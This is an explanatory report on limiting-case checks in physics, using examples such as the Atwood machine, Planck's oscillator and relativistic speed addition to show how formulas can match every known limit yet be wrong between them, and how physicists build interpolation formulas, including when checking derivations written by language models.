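# Physics formulas that are right in every known limit and wrong in between

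## What is a limiting-case check?

A limiting-case check is a test physicists run on a formula after deriving it. They pick an extreme or especially simple case whose answer they already know and see whether the formula gives that answer. For example, a formula for a ball falling through air should turn into the formula for a ball falling through empty space when drag becomes negligible. If it doesn't, something went wrong in the derivation. Physics teachers present this check alongside checking units, and *Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving* (2018) describes it as a "sanity check" on a candidate answer.

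In teaching notes from Oregon State University, students learn to check a general formula by finding a case that is easy or that they have solved before, writing down its answer, putting the corresponding value into the formula, and comparing the two results. This only works while the formula is still in letters, because once a student has put in 5 kg and 3 kg, only a single number is left and there is nothing to vary. *Problem Solving and the Use of Math in Physics Courses* points out that a formula in letters is a whole collection of results, covering every situation with the same physics and different values of the quantities. A limiting-case check tests the few results in that collection that are easy to judge.

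### Two masses over a pulley

A standard classroom example is the Atwood machine, which the English mathematician George Atwood invented in 1784 to test the laws of motion. Two masses, m₁ and m₂, hang from the ends of a string that runs over a pulley. Assume that the string and the pulley weigh nothing, that the string does not stretch and that there is no friction. Count the acceleration a as positive when m₁ moves down, which means that m₂ moves up. Two forces act on each mass, its weight and the pull T of the string, so Newton's second law gives

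m₁g − T = m₁a

T − m₂g = m₂a

where g is the acceleration of free fall. Adding the two equations removes T and leaves

a = g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂).

If the masses are equal, the formula gives a = 0, as it should, because equal weights balance. If m₂ is zero, it gives a = g, because a mass with nothing on the other end of its string falls freely. If m₁ is zero, it gives a = −g, which is the same fall on the other side.

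Suppose someone gives the weight of the second mass the wrong sign and writes T + m₂g = m₂a. Adding the equations then gives a = g(m₁ + m₂)/(m₁ + m₂) = g. The units are right, and so is the result for m₂ = 0. But for equal masses the formula also gives an acceleration of g, when a balanced pair should not accelerate at all, so the solver knows there is a mistake. Suppose instead that someone swaps the masses in the numerator and gets g(m₂ − m₁)/(m₁ + m₂). This formula correctly gives zero for equal masses, so it takes a second check, m₂ = 0, to reveal the mistake: the formula gives −g, which would mean that a single mass on the string accelerates upwards.

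The case also has to be one where the answer is known independently. With 5 kg on one side and 3 kg on the other, the formula gives a quarter of g, and hardly anyone can tell by intuition whether that is right. *Sensemaking of physics equations* (Hofmann, Klein and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with an object sliding down a slope with friction. At an angle of 27° the formula gives a number, but only a measurement could show whether it is correct, so substituting 27° doesn't test the formula. At 90° the slope is a vertical wall and the object no longer presses against it, so there is no friction and the acceleration has to be g.

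### The ends and the range between them

The two masses in the pulley formula matter only through their ratio. Write r for m₂/m₁, divide the top and bottom of the formula by m₁, and it becomes

a/g = (1 − r)/(1 + r).

The ratio r is a dimensionless parameter, which means it is a ratio of two quantities with the same units. Its size determines which physical effect dominates. Physicists prefer such ratios because a quantity with units is large or small only compared with another quantity. A mass of one kilogram is large compared with that of a grain of sand but small compared with that of a car.

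A limiting case is one in which a dimensionless parameter goes to zero, infinity or another special value where the answer is known. For the pulley, these values are r = 0, r = ∞ and r = 1. Hofmann and colleagues reserve "limiting case" for a value that a quantity approaches without reaching, and use "special case" for a value that can be substituted directly, such as equal masses. They also note that much of the teaching literature treats limiting cases as a kind of special case. This report uses "limiting case" for both because the logic of the test is the same.

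Near a limit, a formula usually splits into one large part and a series of smaller ones. When r is small, the pulley formula expands to

a/g = 1 − 2r + 2r² − …

The 1 is the leading term, the largest part of the formula in that limit. The others are subleading terms, corrections that become negligible beside it as r approaches 0. If the second mass is a hundredth of the first, the leading term alone is off by about 2 percent, and including −2r removes nearly all of that error. An ordinary limit check tests only the leading term, so someone who had derived 1 − 3r instead of 1 − 2r would pass it at r = 0.

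Further from the limit, the split into a leading term and corrections stops being useful. If the second mass is half the first, the leading term gives 1, the first correction lowers the total to 0, and the true answer is 1/3. This case lies in the intermediate regime, or crossover, which is the range between the limits where no effect dominates.

One way to get values there is to build a formula from the limits themselves. The course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Art of Approximation in Science and Engineering* (2008) do this for the pulley without solving Newton's equations. They use a different dimensionless parameter, x = (m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂), because swapping the two masses changes only its sign, as it does for the acceleration. With downward motion of m₁ counted as positive, the known values of a/g are 1 at x = 1, 0 at x = 0 and −1 at x = −1. The notes' guess is the simplest curve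 through these three points, the straight line a/g = x.

This kind of formula, built to match known behaviour in two or more limits and to give values between them, is called an interpolation formula. The guess for the pulley happens to be exactly right, but the three points did not guarantee this. The formula a/g = x³ also passes through them, and it would give an acceleration of g/8 where the true value is g/2.

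### Why physicists rely on the check, and what a pass is worth

A limiting-case check is easy to do because the person making it does not need to know the full answer already. One substitution and a moment's thought about a simple situation are enough, and this often takes only a minute. Morin (2014), in *Problem-solving strategies*, a chapter of a mechanics problem book, adds that people generally have much better intuition about limiting cases than about ordinary values.

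His example is a beach ball dropped from rest, with air drag proportional to its speed. The ball's speed after a time t is

v = (mg/b)(1 − e^(−bt/m))

where m is its mass and b measures the strength of the drag. The dimensionless parameter here is bt/m, the time since release divided by the time m/b that drag needs to take hold. When it is small, the formula reduces to v = gt, which is free fall. When it is large, the exponential dies away and the speed settles at mg/b, where drag balances weight. Now put a mistaken factor of 2 in front. Nothing in the full formula looks odd, and a check of units cannot detect a pure number. But the short-time limit becomes 2gt, twice the speed of free fall, and any physics student can see that this is wrong.

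The same example shows how little we can learn from the two limits about the motion between them. At t = m/b, the free-fall formula and the terminal-speed formula both give a speed of mg/b, but the ball is moving at only 63 percent of that speed.

Working physicists rate checks of this kind highly. Hofmann and colleagues surveyed 31 of them, from doctoral candidates to professors, about five ways of making sense of a formula, including checking limiting cases and units. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement that these are indispensable tools for physicists averaged 0.86. The respondents also judged limiting cases harder for students than units (0.51 against 0.30). The survey was small, took place at one university, and measured opinions about the checks rather than how often anyone performs them. Students seldom perform them unprompted. In *Analytic Framework for Students' Use of Mathematics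 in Upper-Division Physics* (2013), only 8 percent of 172 students explicitly tried to check their exam work, and those who did looked almost exclusively at limits. Many of the mistakes in the study led to wrong units or wrong limiting behaviour, so a check could have caught them.

Morin says that a limiting case can show that an answer is definitely wrong, but not that it is definitely right. A pass proves only that the formula gives the known leading term in the limits tested. It is still some evidence for the formula elsewhere, because many mistakes would also make the formula wrong in a limit, as both sign errors in the pulley problem did. The strength of this evidence depends on how many wrong formulas would also pass, and there can be whole families of them. Morin notes in a parenthesis that a wrong answer can be correct in a limit by "pure luck".

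In frontier research, too, a claim can pass its checks and still be wrong. *DualityCert* (Yu, 2026) describes a program that tests proposed dualities, which are claims that two different quantum theories lead to the same physics at low energies. Experiments are typically unavailable in this field, and consistency checks are the main way to judge a proposal. The program runs several such checks, none of them limiting-case checks, and issues a certificate to a claim that passes. The certificate means only that the program found no inconsistency in what it tested.

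### Machine-written derivations

Yu also observes that people increasingly use language models for long derivations in theoretical physics, and that usually no machine checks the output. A language model is an AI system trained to continue text, and it can write derivations and formulas. Many models have a thinking mode, in which they write out extended working before answering. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this working a chain of thought. According to *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), giving a model more computation for this working can improve its results more than making the model larger.

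Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested 39 models on quantum field theory and compared each final answer with a reference answer. An algebra program first checked for an exact match, and another language model judged any answer the program could not confirm as a match. A formula that is right only in its limits should fail this comparison.

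A reader with a new result has no known answer to compare it with, and the derivation may be very long. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026), a physics professor, describes supervising Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation and finishing a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. The work took more than 110 drafts and 36 million tokens, the words and fragments of words that these models process. Nobody could check that much text line by line in the time it took to produce. A limit check needs only the final formula, so the reader can do it without trusting or following the derivation, however long it is. An early mistake that carries through to the result may well show up in a limit, so a limit check is a natural place to start.

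The reader may also have to choose the limits. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* that models show some ability to work out a special case when told to, but that their ability to pick useful cases unprompted is still underdeveloped. This is a position paper that doesn't measure how often models fail at this, and some of the failures it lists, such as miscounting the letters in a word, are familiar from older models. The limits a reader thinks of first tend to be the famous ones. Those probably also appear most often in a model's training text, so the model's formula might match them even if its derivation is faulty.

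A formula can agree with every limiting case a physicist knows and still give wrong values in between. Such a formula contains a limit-matching error, which vanishes in every limit checked but not in the intermediate regime. The problem is to find out whether and how often language models produce such formulas, and which further checks and test problems would expose them.

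## How can a formula be right in every limit and still be wrong?

A limit check tests only a formula's leading terms, so it misses any error that is negligible compared with those terms in both limits, even if the error is large in between. Such errors are easy to introduce, even into a formula as well established as the one for the average energy of a vibrating system at a given temperature.

### The oscillator and its decoy

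An oscillator is anything that vibrates at a fixed frequency ν, such as the two atoms of a molecule or a single mode of the light inside a hot oven. In quantum theory, it can hold energy only in whole quanta of size hν, where h is Planck's constant. Heat supplies energy in amounts of about kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The dimensionless parameter is the ratio of these two energies, x = hν/kT.

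The probability that the oscillator holds j quanta is proportional to e^(−jx). To get the average number of quanta, add up j·e^(−jx) over all j and divide by the sum of e^(−jx). The first sum is e^(−x)/(1 − e^(−x))² and the second is 1/(1 − e^(−x)), so the average is

n(x) = 1/(e^x − 1).

The average energy is this number times hν. Planck found that energy formula in 1900 by interpolating between two frequency ranges, as *Blackbody Radiation in Classical Physics* (2017) recounts.

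When x is small, e^x is close to 1 + x, so n(x) is close to 1/x. The average energy is then kT, the value from classical physics, where energy can take any value. When x is large, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and n(x) is close to e^(−x). A single quantum then requires far more energy than heat usually supplies, so the oscillator nearly always has no quanta.

Now take the formula (1 + 1/x)e^(−x). For small x the exponential is close to 1 and 1/x is much larger than 1, so the formula gives 1/x. For large x the 1/x disappears and leaves e^(−x). Both leading terms are right, but the formula is wrong. It is a decoy formula, a wrong formula that someone constructs on purpose to agree with the right one in the chosen limits. Dividing it by n(x) gives its error curve, (1 + 1/x)(1 − e^(−x)):

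| x | Correct n(x) | Decoy | Decoy ÷ correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.501 | 99.995 | 1.005 |
| 0.1 | 9.508 | 9.953 | 1.047 |
| 0.5 | 1.541 | 1.820 | 1.180 |
| 1 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 1.264 |
| 1.8 | 0.198 | 0.257 | 1.298 |
| 3 | 0.0524 | 0.0664 | 1.267 |
| 5 | 0.00678 | 0.00809 | 1.192 |
| 10 | 4.54 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.99 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.100 |
| 100 | 3.72 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 3.76 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1.010 |

The decoy is 26 percent too high at x = 1, where the energy of one quantum equals kT, and its error peaks at about 30 percent near x = 1.8. The error shrinks slowly on either side of the peak. The ratio of the decoy to the correct value is roughly 1 + x/2 at small x and 1 + 1/x at large x, so the decoy stays more than 5 percent too high from x = 0.11 to x = 20. Over that range the correct value falls from more than 8 quanta to about two billionths of a quantum.

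Someone who checked the low end with numbers instead of algebra would even prefer the decoy. At x = 0.01 the limiting formula 1/x gives 100. The decoy gives 99.995, while the correct formula gives 99.501. The expansions for small x explain why:

correct: 1/x − 1/2 + x/12 − …

decoy: 1/x + 0 − x/2 + …

The decoy lacks the −1/2, so it stays closer to the leading term than the right answer does.

This decoy is easy to arrive at because it is the sum of two historical formulas. In terms of n(x), Wilhelm Wien's 1896 radiation law is e^(−x), which is right at high frequencies and wrong at low ones. Lord Rayleigh's 1900 law is e^(−x)/x. Textbooks usually print Rayleigh's law without the exponential, so that it grows without bound at high frequencies, but Bomark and Renstrøm (2024) point out in *The Ultraviolet myth* that the original paper included the exponential. Adding Wien's law to Rayleigh's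 gives (1 + 1/x)e^(−x).

### What the check compares

Rayleigh's law on its own would pass a looser check. In *Heuristic Derivation of Blackbody Radiation Laws using Principles of Dimensional Analysis*, Kramm and Herbert (2008) list conditions for a radiation law, some of which go back to Paul Ehrenfest. The law must approach the classical result at low frequencies, fall fast enough at high frequencies to keep the total energy finite, and have a maximum in between. Rayleigh's law meets all of these conditions, but its total energy is 2 in units where the correct value is π⁴/15, or about 6.49, so it misses more than two thirds of the radiation. At high frequencies it goes to zero but is too small by a factor of x, an error that can be found by comparing leading terms but not by checking only that the formula goes to zero.

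A formula can also have the right power in a limit but the wrong number in front of it. Li and Meurice, in *A Tractable Example of Perturbation Theory with a Field Cutoff*, studied a quantum particle on a spring between two hard walls, each a distance x_max from the centre. They derived a formula for its lowest energy by assuming that the walls are far apart, then tested it with the walls close together. In units where the constants of the problem equal 1, the formula gives 1/x_max² there, but the correct result is 1.234/x_max². Anyone who checked only that the energy grows as the inverse square of the distance would accept a value that is 19 percent too low.

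A formula can also fail in a limit and do well elsewhere. Max Thiesen's radiation law, another rival of Planck's from the same period, corresponds to e^(−x)/√x. It fails at low frequencies, where its average energy goes to zero instead of kT. Kramm and Herbert chose its two constants to match the measured total radiation and the position of the peak, and with those values it comes within about 1 percent of Planck's law at the peak. They remark that measurements alone might not have been enough to decide between the two laws.

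### A recipe for wrong formulas

The oscillator decoy isn't a lucky find. Take any correct formula f(x) and multiply it by

1 + C·x^p/(1 + x)^(p+q)

where p and q are whole numbers of at least 1 and C is any constant. When x is small, the denominator is close to 1 and the factor becomes 1 + C·x^p. When x is large, it becomes 1 + C/x^q. In both cases it goes to 1, so the new formula has the same leading terms as f(x). In between, the error rises to a single peak at x = p/q. If p = q, the peak is at x = 1 and its height is C/4^p. With p = q = 1 and C = 1.2, for example, the new formula is 30 percent too high at x = 1. The oscillator decoy's error has a similar shape, since it grows in proportion to x at one end and dies away as 1/x at the other.

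Comparing any finite number of terms still leaves C free, because large enough p and q put the change beyond those terms. Suppose that f(x) starts as a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … near zero, and that someone compares the coefficients up to x². If p = 3, the first coefficient that changes is that of x³, which becomes a₃ + C·a₀, so none of the compared coefficients depends on C. A large enough q does the same for powers of 1/x at large x.

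Comparing more terms still helps. To keep the error at 30 percent, C has to grow by a factor of 4 each time p and q both increase by 1. It is 1.2 when p and q are 1, 19.2 when they are 3, and about 1,230 when they are 6. An ordinary slip in a derivation is more likely to produce a stray factor of 2 than one of 1,230. So agreement in many terms makes a large error in the middle less plausible, assuming that realistic mistakes have moderate coefficients. That assumption doesn't follow from the limits themselves.

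In *On Perturbation theory improved by Strong coupling expansion*, Honda (2014) found the same freedom while trying to build good interpolation formulas. He took an integral whose exact value he knew and constructed several formulas that matched its expansions at both ends. Two of them matched the same three coefficients at each end (some of which are zero), but one was never off by more than 0.09 percent, while the other was off by as much as 1.9 percent. Formulas that matched more coefficients were usually, but not always, more accurate. One that matched only two at each end came closer to the integral than the worse of these two. Honda also notes that a weighted average of two formulas that match both ends will match them too. Because the weight can be any number, any two different formulas that match both ends can be combined into infinitely many others.

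Someone might hope that matching all the terms would settle it. It doesn't, because some functions vanish faster than any power. Multiply f(x) by

1 + C·exp(−x − 1/x).

Near x = 0 the important factor is e^(−1/x). If y = 1/x, then y grows as x shrinks. The series for e^y has only positive terms, one of which is y^(N+1)/(N+1)!, so e^y is larger than that term. Therefore y^N·e^(−y) is smaller than (N+1)!/y, which goes to zero as y grows. This means e^(−1/x) becomes negligible compared with x^N for every N, so every coefficient of its power series at x = 0 is zero. Similarly, e^(−x) becomes negligible compared with every power of 1/x as x grows. The new formula therefore agrees with f(x) to every order in powers at both ends, for any value of C, but at x = 1 it is wrong by a fraction C/e², or about 0.135C.

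Honda gives an example that separates what each end can reveal:

F(g) = g/(1 + g) + c₁e^(−1/g) + c₂e^(−g) + c₃e^(−g−1/g)

Here g takes the place of x. The power series for small g contains the first and third terms, since e^(−g) is 1 − g + … there and e^(−1/g) contributes nothing. The series for large g contains the first and second terms, since e^(−1/g) is 1 − 1/g + … there and e^(−g) contributes nothing. Together the two series determine c₁ and c₂. The last term contributes to neither, so c₃ could be anything. Honda proposed a method for picking the best interpolation formula using the two expansions, and he acknowledges that it can't resolve a term of this kind.

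The table below compares three of these factors, with C chosen so that each gives a 30 percent error at x = 1. For all three, the error at x is the same as at 1/x.

| Factor | What agrees at each end | Error at x = 0.5 and 2 | Error at x = 0.1 and 10 | Error at x = 0.01 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1.2x/(1 + x)² | Leading term | 27% | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| 1 + 19.2x³/(1 + x)⁶ | Leading term and two corrections | 21% | 1.1% | 0.002% |
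| 1 + 2.2exp(−x − 1/x) | All powers | 18% | 0.009% | Below 10⁻⁴⁰% |

The more closely a formula matches the correct result at the ends, the more its error concentrates around x = 1. A numerical check at x = 10 would probably raise suspicion about the formula in the first row, but almost nobody would worry about a discrepancy of 0.009 percent.

For the oscillator, the last factor in the table needs a small adjustment. The oscillator's corrections at large x are exponentials, because n(x) = e^(−x) + e^(−2x) + e^(−3x) + …, and the factor would change the coefficient of e^(−2x) from 1 to 1 + C. Using exp(−x² − 1/x) instead avoids this, since e^(−x²) eventually becomes smaller than e^(−Nx) for every N. The error at x = 1 stays the same.

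### Errors that vanish when either effect is absent

The cases so far have one dimensionless parameter, with a limit at each end of its range. Many formulas combine two effects, each with its own parameter, and the usual check is to switch off one effect at a time. This check can miss an error in a cross term, which contains both parameters multiplied together, because setting either parameter to zero removes the whole term.

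The relativistic rule for adding speeds is a good example. Suppose that a spaceship passes the Earth at speed u and fires a probe forwards at speed v relative to itself. Measure speeds as fractions of the speed of light, so that both lie between 0 and 1. An observer on Earth sees the probe move at

w = (u + v)/(1 + uv).

The decoy formula to compare with this is w = u + v − uv. If u or v is zero, because the ship is at rest or doesn't fire the probe forwards, the decoy gives the other speed, as it should. At everyday speeds it gives almost exactly the ordinary sum, because uv is tiny. For two speeds of 30 metres per second, u and v are each about 10⁻⁷ and uv is about 10⁻¹⁴. If v = 1, it gives u + 1 − u = 1, so light still travels at the speed of light for the observer on Earth. Swapping u and v doesn't change the result.

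It even passes a more demanding test. If the probe fires a second probe, the final speed shouldn't depend on which pair of speeds one combines first. Rearranging the decoy gives 1 − w = (1 − u)(1 − v), so combining speeds just multiplies these factors, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. (Readers may recognise the formula from probability theory, where it gives the chance that at least one of two independent events happens.)

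But for u = v = 0.5 the decoy gives 0.75, and the correct answer is 0.80. Subtracting one formula from the other shows exactly how the error escapes the checks:

correct − decoy = uv(1 − u)(1 − v)/(1 + uv)

Each possible pair of speeds can be plotted as a point in a square, with u along one side and v along the other. The four edges are the limiting cases, and the error is zero on all of them because one of its factors u, v, 1 − u and 1 − v is zero on each edge. Everywhere inside the square the decoy is too low. The relative error is largest at u = v = 1/3, where the decoy gives 0.556 instead of 0.600, which is 7.4 percent too low.

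The decoy is a poor approximation even at moderately low speeds. The first correction to the plain sum should be −uv(u + v), which contains three factors of speed, but the decoy's correction is −uv, which contains only two. At u = v = 0.1, the correct answer is 0.198. The decoy gives 0.190, which is less accurate than the 0.200 given by the plain sum, even though the plain sum ignores relativity. The decoy still passes the low-speed limit check because either correction is negligible compared with u + v when both speeds are small enough.

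Cross terms are also routine in calculations where nobody is trying to hide anything. Li and Meurice's particle between walls can feel two forces, a spring force of strength ω² and a stiffer one of strength λ that comes from an energy proportional to the fourth power of the displacement. With the walls at a distance of 1, their expansion of the lowest energy begins

E = 1.234 + 0.0654ω² + 0.0411λ − 0.00117λω² + …

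where the dots include squares and higher powers. Setting λ = 0 tests only the terms in ω², and setting ω = 0 tests only the terms in λ. Neither says anything about the coefficient −0.00117. If ω² and λ are both 10, leaving out this and all the other products of λ and ω² makes the energy about 4 percent too high. With three effects, there can also be terms that vanish unless all three are present, and then even checking every pair of effects is not enough.

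### Four kinds of limit-matching error

It helps to sort limit-matching errors by what is wrong with the formula, because this determines which additional comparison could reveal the mistake.

| Kind of error | Why the limits miss it | Example | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong subleading coefficient | The correction is negligible beside the leading term | Oscillator decoy | 30% too high near x = 1.8 |
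| Wrong cross term | The term is zero when either effect is absent | Speed-addition decoy | 7% too low at u = v = 1/3 |
| Missing non-monotonic feature | The peak or dip lies between the limits | Four magnets, below | 20% too low at the peak |
| Missing exponentially small term | The term is smaller than every power near the limit | Particle between walls, below | 27% too low at x_max = 1 |

The kinds can overlap. For instance, a formula that misses a peak will often have a wrong subleading coefficient too. Classifying it by the missed peak emphasizes that the person who wrote it has the wrong overall picture of what happens between the limits, as well as a wrong number.

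A formula can match both limits and still be wrong between them if the true curve is non-monotonic, meaning that it changes direction. Honda's paper includes the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. The smallest case he treats has four magnets in a square, with opposite edges joined. Adding up the sixteen possible arrangements gives the energy's variance per magnet, a measure of how strongly the energy fluctuates, as 16(3c + 1)/(c + 3)². Here c = cosh(8J/T), where J is the strength of the coupling and T is the temperature in energy units. At very high temperature c is 1 and the variance is 4. At very low temperature c is huge and the variance falls off as 48/c. The formula 48/(c + 11) matches both limits and falls steadily between them. But as the temperature drops, the true curve first rises to 4.5 at c = 7/3, where the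 formula gives only 3.6.

Using more information from the two ends reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. For a grid of 25 magnets, Honda's best formula used fifteen coefficients, eight from the high-temperature end and seven from the low. It put the peak in almost the right place but was about 8 percent off near the peak. On an infinite grid, the specific heat becomes infinite at the temperature where the magnets collectively change phase, and no smooth formula can reproduce that.

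The intermediate range can also behave unexpectedly without containing a peak. Kogan (2008), in *Scaling crossovers in activated escape of nonequilibrium systems*, computed the barrier that random noise must overcome to knock a driven oscillator out of one steady vibration and into another. Near the point where the first vibration ceases to exist, theory predicts that the barrier grows as the 1.5th power of the distance from that point, and the computation agreed. Further away, for switches from the weaker vibration to the stronger, the barrier grew roughly as the 1.3th power. Kogan had no theory for this exponent and treated it as an interpolation, so it may be just a convenient description of a gradual change. Either way, extending the 1.5 law into that range would give the wrong growth.

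Exponentially small terms are the hardest of the four to notice, and they do occur in physics problems. When only the spring force acts on Li and Meurice's particle and ω = 1, its lowest energy is 1/2 if the walls are infinitely far away. Moving the walls in raises this energy by about 2x_max·e^(−x_max²)/√π, which is small because the particle is very unlikely to be far enough out to meet a wall. At x_max = 7 the increase is about 4 × 10⁻²¹. No expansion in powers of 1/x_max contains this term.

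Now suppose that someone joins the two known energies by writing

E = 1/2 + (π²/8x_max²)·e^(−x_max²).

When the walls are close together, this formula has the correct leading term, π²/(8x_max²), where π²/8 is the 1.234 from before. When they are far apart, it gives 1/2 and is correct to every power of 1/x_max, but its exponential term is too small by a factor that grows as x_max³. At x_max = 1 it gives 0.954, while Li and Meurice's series gives 1.298.

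## How do physicists build a formula that joins two limits?

Physicists join two limits when they know how a quantity behaves at both ends of a range but have no usable formula for the middle. They assume a form with unknown coefficients, called an ansatz, and choose the coefficients so that the formula reproduces the known limits. The limits don't determine the values in between, so those values depend on the ansatz. A cooling wall is a good test case because the formula can be compared with the exact solution.

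### A cooling wall

Suppose that a thick wall has the same temperature throughout when cold air starts to flow past its surface. Let M be the fraction of the original temperature difference between surface and air that remains after a time t. Solving the equation for heat conduction gives

M(x) = e^(x²) erfc(x), with x = (h/k)√(αt).

Here h measures how easily heat passes from the surface to the air, k is the thermal conductivity of the wall, and α measures how fast temperature changes spread through it. The complementary error function, erfc(x), is the area under the curve (2/√π)e^(−u²) to the right of u = x. The dimensionless parameter x is the ratio of two lengths: √(αt), roughly the depth the chill has reached, and k/h, the thickness of wall that resists heat flow as much as the air at the surface does. For a brick wall in still air, x reaches 1 after about three hours.

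The expansions at the two ends are

small x: M = 1 − 2x/√π + x² − …

large x: M = 1/(√π x) − 1/(2√π x³) + …

so the leading terms are 1 and 1/(√π x). At x = 1 the exact value is 0.428.

Programs may have to evaluate functions like this one millions of times, so approximations are useful even though exact formulas exist. Ren and MacKenzie, in *Closed-form approximations to the Error and Complementary Error Functions*, propose one for atmospheric science. *Global approximations to the error function* (2025) looks for formulas that can be coded without branches, since modern processors can run such code up to 16 times faster.

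### Adding the limits or their reciprocals

Adding the limits is the most obvious way to join them, but the result, 1 + 1/(√π x), fails at both ends. It grows without bound as x goes to 0, and it levels off at 1 when x is large. A sum follows its larger term, so adding works only if the true value follows the larger limiting form at each end, whereas M follows the smaller one.

The reciprocal 1/M does follow the larger one. It is close to 1 for small x and close to √π x for large x, and each of these is negligible where the other applies. Adding them gives 1/M ≈ 1 + √π x, or

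M ≈ 1/(1 + √π x).

At x = 1 the formula gives 0.361, which is 16 percent too low, and the error is largest near that point. For a wall that started 30 °C warmer than the air, the formula predicts a surface 10.8 °C warmer than the air, while the correct difference is 12.8 °C.

Adding reciprocals treats the chilled part of the wall and the air at its surface like two electrical resistances in series. In units of the air's resistance, the formula gives the wall a resistance of √π x, or 1.77x, which is correct if the surface has been at a constant temperature from the start. But at first the heat flow is nearly constant instead, and the wall's resistance is only 2x/√π, or 1.13x. The formula therefore overestimates the wall's resistance at early times, so it predicts too little heat arriving from inside and a surface that is too cold.

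### The Churchill-Usagi blend

Engineers often use a more flexible version of the same idea, named after Churchill and Usagi. If y₀ and y₁ are the two limiting forms, the blend is

y = (y₀^n + y₁^n)^(1/n).

With n = 1 the formula is the sum of the limits, and with n = −1 it adds their reciprocals. The further n is from zero, the more sharply the formula switches from one limit to the other. The ansatz assumes that one number is enough to describe the crossover, and that the crossover has the same shape on both sides of the point where the limiting forms cross.

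The limits don't determine n, so we have to choose it using a value between them. For the wall, the limiting forms cross at x = 1/√π, or about 0.56, where both equal 1 and the blend equals 2^(1/n). The exact value there is 0.584, which requires n = −1.29. The resulting formula is never wrong by more than about 4 percent. If we instead choose n to match the exact value at x = 1, we get n = −1.36, and the largest error is about 5 percent, near x = 0.2. The formula then agrees perfectly at x = 1 only because we used that value to choose n.

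Muzychka and Yovanovich (2002), in *Laminar Flow Friction and Heat Transfer in Non-Circular Ducts and Channels*, follow this procedure for heat transfer near the entrance of a duct. The dimensionless parameter is the Prandtl number, which compares how fast a fluid spreads momentum with how fast it spreads heat. Solutions are available for very small and very large Prandtl numbers, and an exact solution is available for a Prandtl number of 1. To match the exact solution, the combined formula needs an exponent of −4.537 for a wall at constant temperature and −4.598 for a wall with constant heat flow. For simplicity, they use −4.5 for both.

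The model for the whole duct joins the result for long ducts to one for short ducts with an exponent of about 5, and then joins both to a third result for the region where the flow itself is still developing. One of the short-duct limits has a changed coefficient to fit data better, so the formula no longer reproduces that limit exactly. The model is accurate to within 10 percent for most common duct shapes.

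The last exponent in this model lies between 2 and 7, and a rough linear rule predicts it to within 30 percent. Muzychka and Yovanovich expect such variations to cause only small errors, which is reasonable for a sharp crossover. Changing an exponent of 5 by 30 percent moves the value at the crossing point by 3 to 6 percent. The same change in the exponent for the wall would move the value by 13 to 21 percent.

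A blend can also approach a limit in the wrong way. In *Periodically modulated traveling waves in integrate-and-fire networks*, Nissel, Erazo-Toscano and colleagues (2026) studied a wave of activity crossing a model of nerve tissue whose connections alternate between stronger and weaker. They asked how large this variation must be to stop the wave, as a function of the variation's spatial frequency, ω. The threshold is a constant, ε₀, for slow variation and grows as m∞ω for rapid variation. Their blend, √(ε₀² + (m∞ω)²), matches both limits, and its largest error over the range they computed is 6.6 percent.

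Most of that error comes from a subleading term, because the blend rises from ε₀ in proportion to ω² while the true threshold rises in proportion to ω. Nissel and colleagues calculated the slope of this linear rise, then added a term under the square root that reproduces it and decays at high frequency. This reduced the largest error to 2.1 percent. They call both formulas empirical and do not claim that the error stays within these bounds elsewhere.

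### Two-point Padé approximants

Instead of adding a correction afterwards, a physicist can build the subleading terms in from the start. A two-point Padé approximant is a ratio of polynomials whose coefficients are chosen to match series expansions at both ends. A suitable one for the wall is

M ≈ (1 + ax)/(1 + bx + cx²).

The formula already equals 1 at x = 0 and falls off as 1/x when x is large. We can determine its three coefficients from three more facts: the two corrections at small x and the leading term at large x.

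To match the corrections, multiply the small-x series by the denominator. The result should equal the numerator:

1 + ax = (1 + bx + cx²)(1 − 2x/√π + x² − …)

Comparing the terms in x gives a = b − 2/√π. The numerator has no term in x², so 0 = c − 2b/√π + 1. For large x the ratio approaches a/(cx), and setting this equal to 1/(√π x) gives c = √π a. Solving the three equations gives

b = √π/(π − 2) ≈ 1.553

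a = b − 2/√π ≈ 0.424

c = √π a = (4 − π)/(π − 2) ≈ 0.752

At x = 1 the formula therefore gives 1.424/3.305, or 0.431, which is only 0.8 percent too high. The largest error has moved from x = 1 to near x = 4, where it reaches 2.3 percent, because at large x the formula has a 1/x² term that the exact series lacks.

We can remove that term if we give up the x² correction at the other end. The conditions are then a = b − 2/√π, c = √π a and c = ab, so b = √π ≈ 1.772, a ≈ 0.644 and c = π − 2 ≈ 1.142. The resulting formula gives 0.420 at x = 1 and is at most 1.8 percent too low. Using two corrections at each end requires a longer ratio with five coefficients, but it reduces the largest error to 0.2 percent.

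M is one of the Mittag-Leffler functions, a family that generalises the exponential and is well suited to Padé approximants. *Global Padé approximations of the generalized Mittag-Leffler function and its inverse* (2013) uses the same ratio of a linear to a quadratic polynomial for other members of the family, and the peak errors in its four plotted examples are between 0.15 and 0.69 percent. *Highly Accurate Global Padé Approximations of Generalized Mittag-Leffler Function and its Inverse* (2019) extends the method to longer polynomials. *Combining arbitrary order global Padé approximation of the Mittag-Leffler function* (2024) fixes 2n coefficients by matching n terms at each end, whereas earlier work matched 2n derivatives at x = 0 alone.

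The ansatz assumes that a ratio of polynomials can follow the true curve between the two limits. Its powers at the two ends must differ by a whole number, and Honda points out that the number of terms to match can't be chosen freely. For the wall, the total number of corrections matched at the two ends must be even. The denominator may also become zero between the limits, which makes the formula infinite where nothing special happens in the physical system.

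### Nested roots

Gluzman and Yukalov, in *Unified Approach to Crossover Phenomena*, list these and other faults of Padé approximants and propose a different ansatz. They start from the expansion at one end and look for a rule that takes each approximation to the next, assuming that successive approximations are related in the same way. They call this property self-similarity. For power series, the rule produces roots inside roots:

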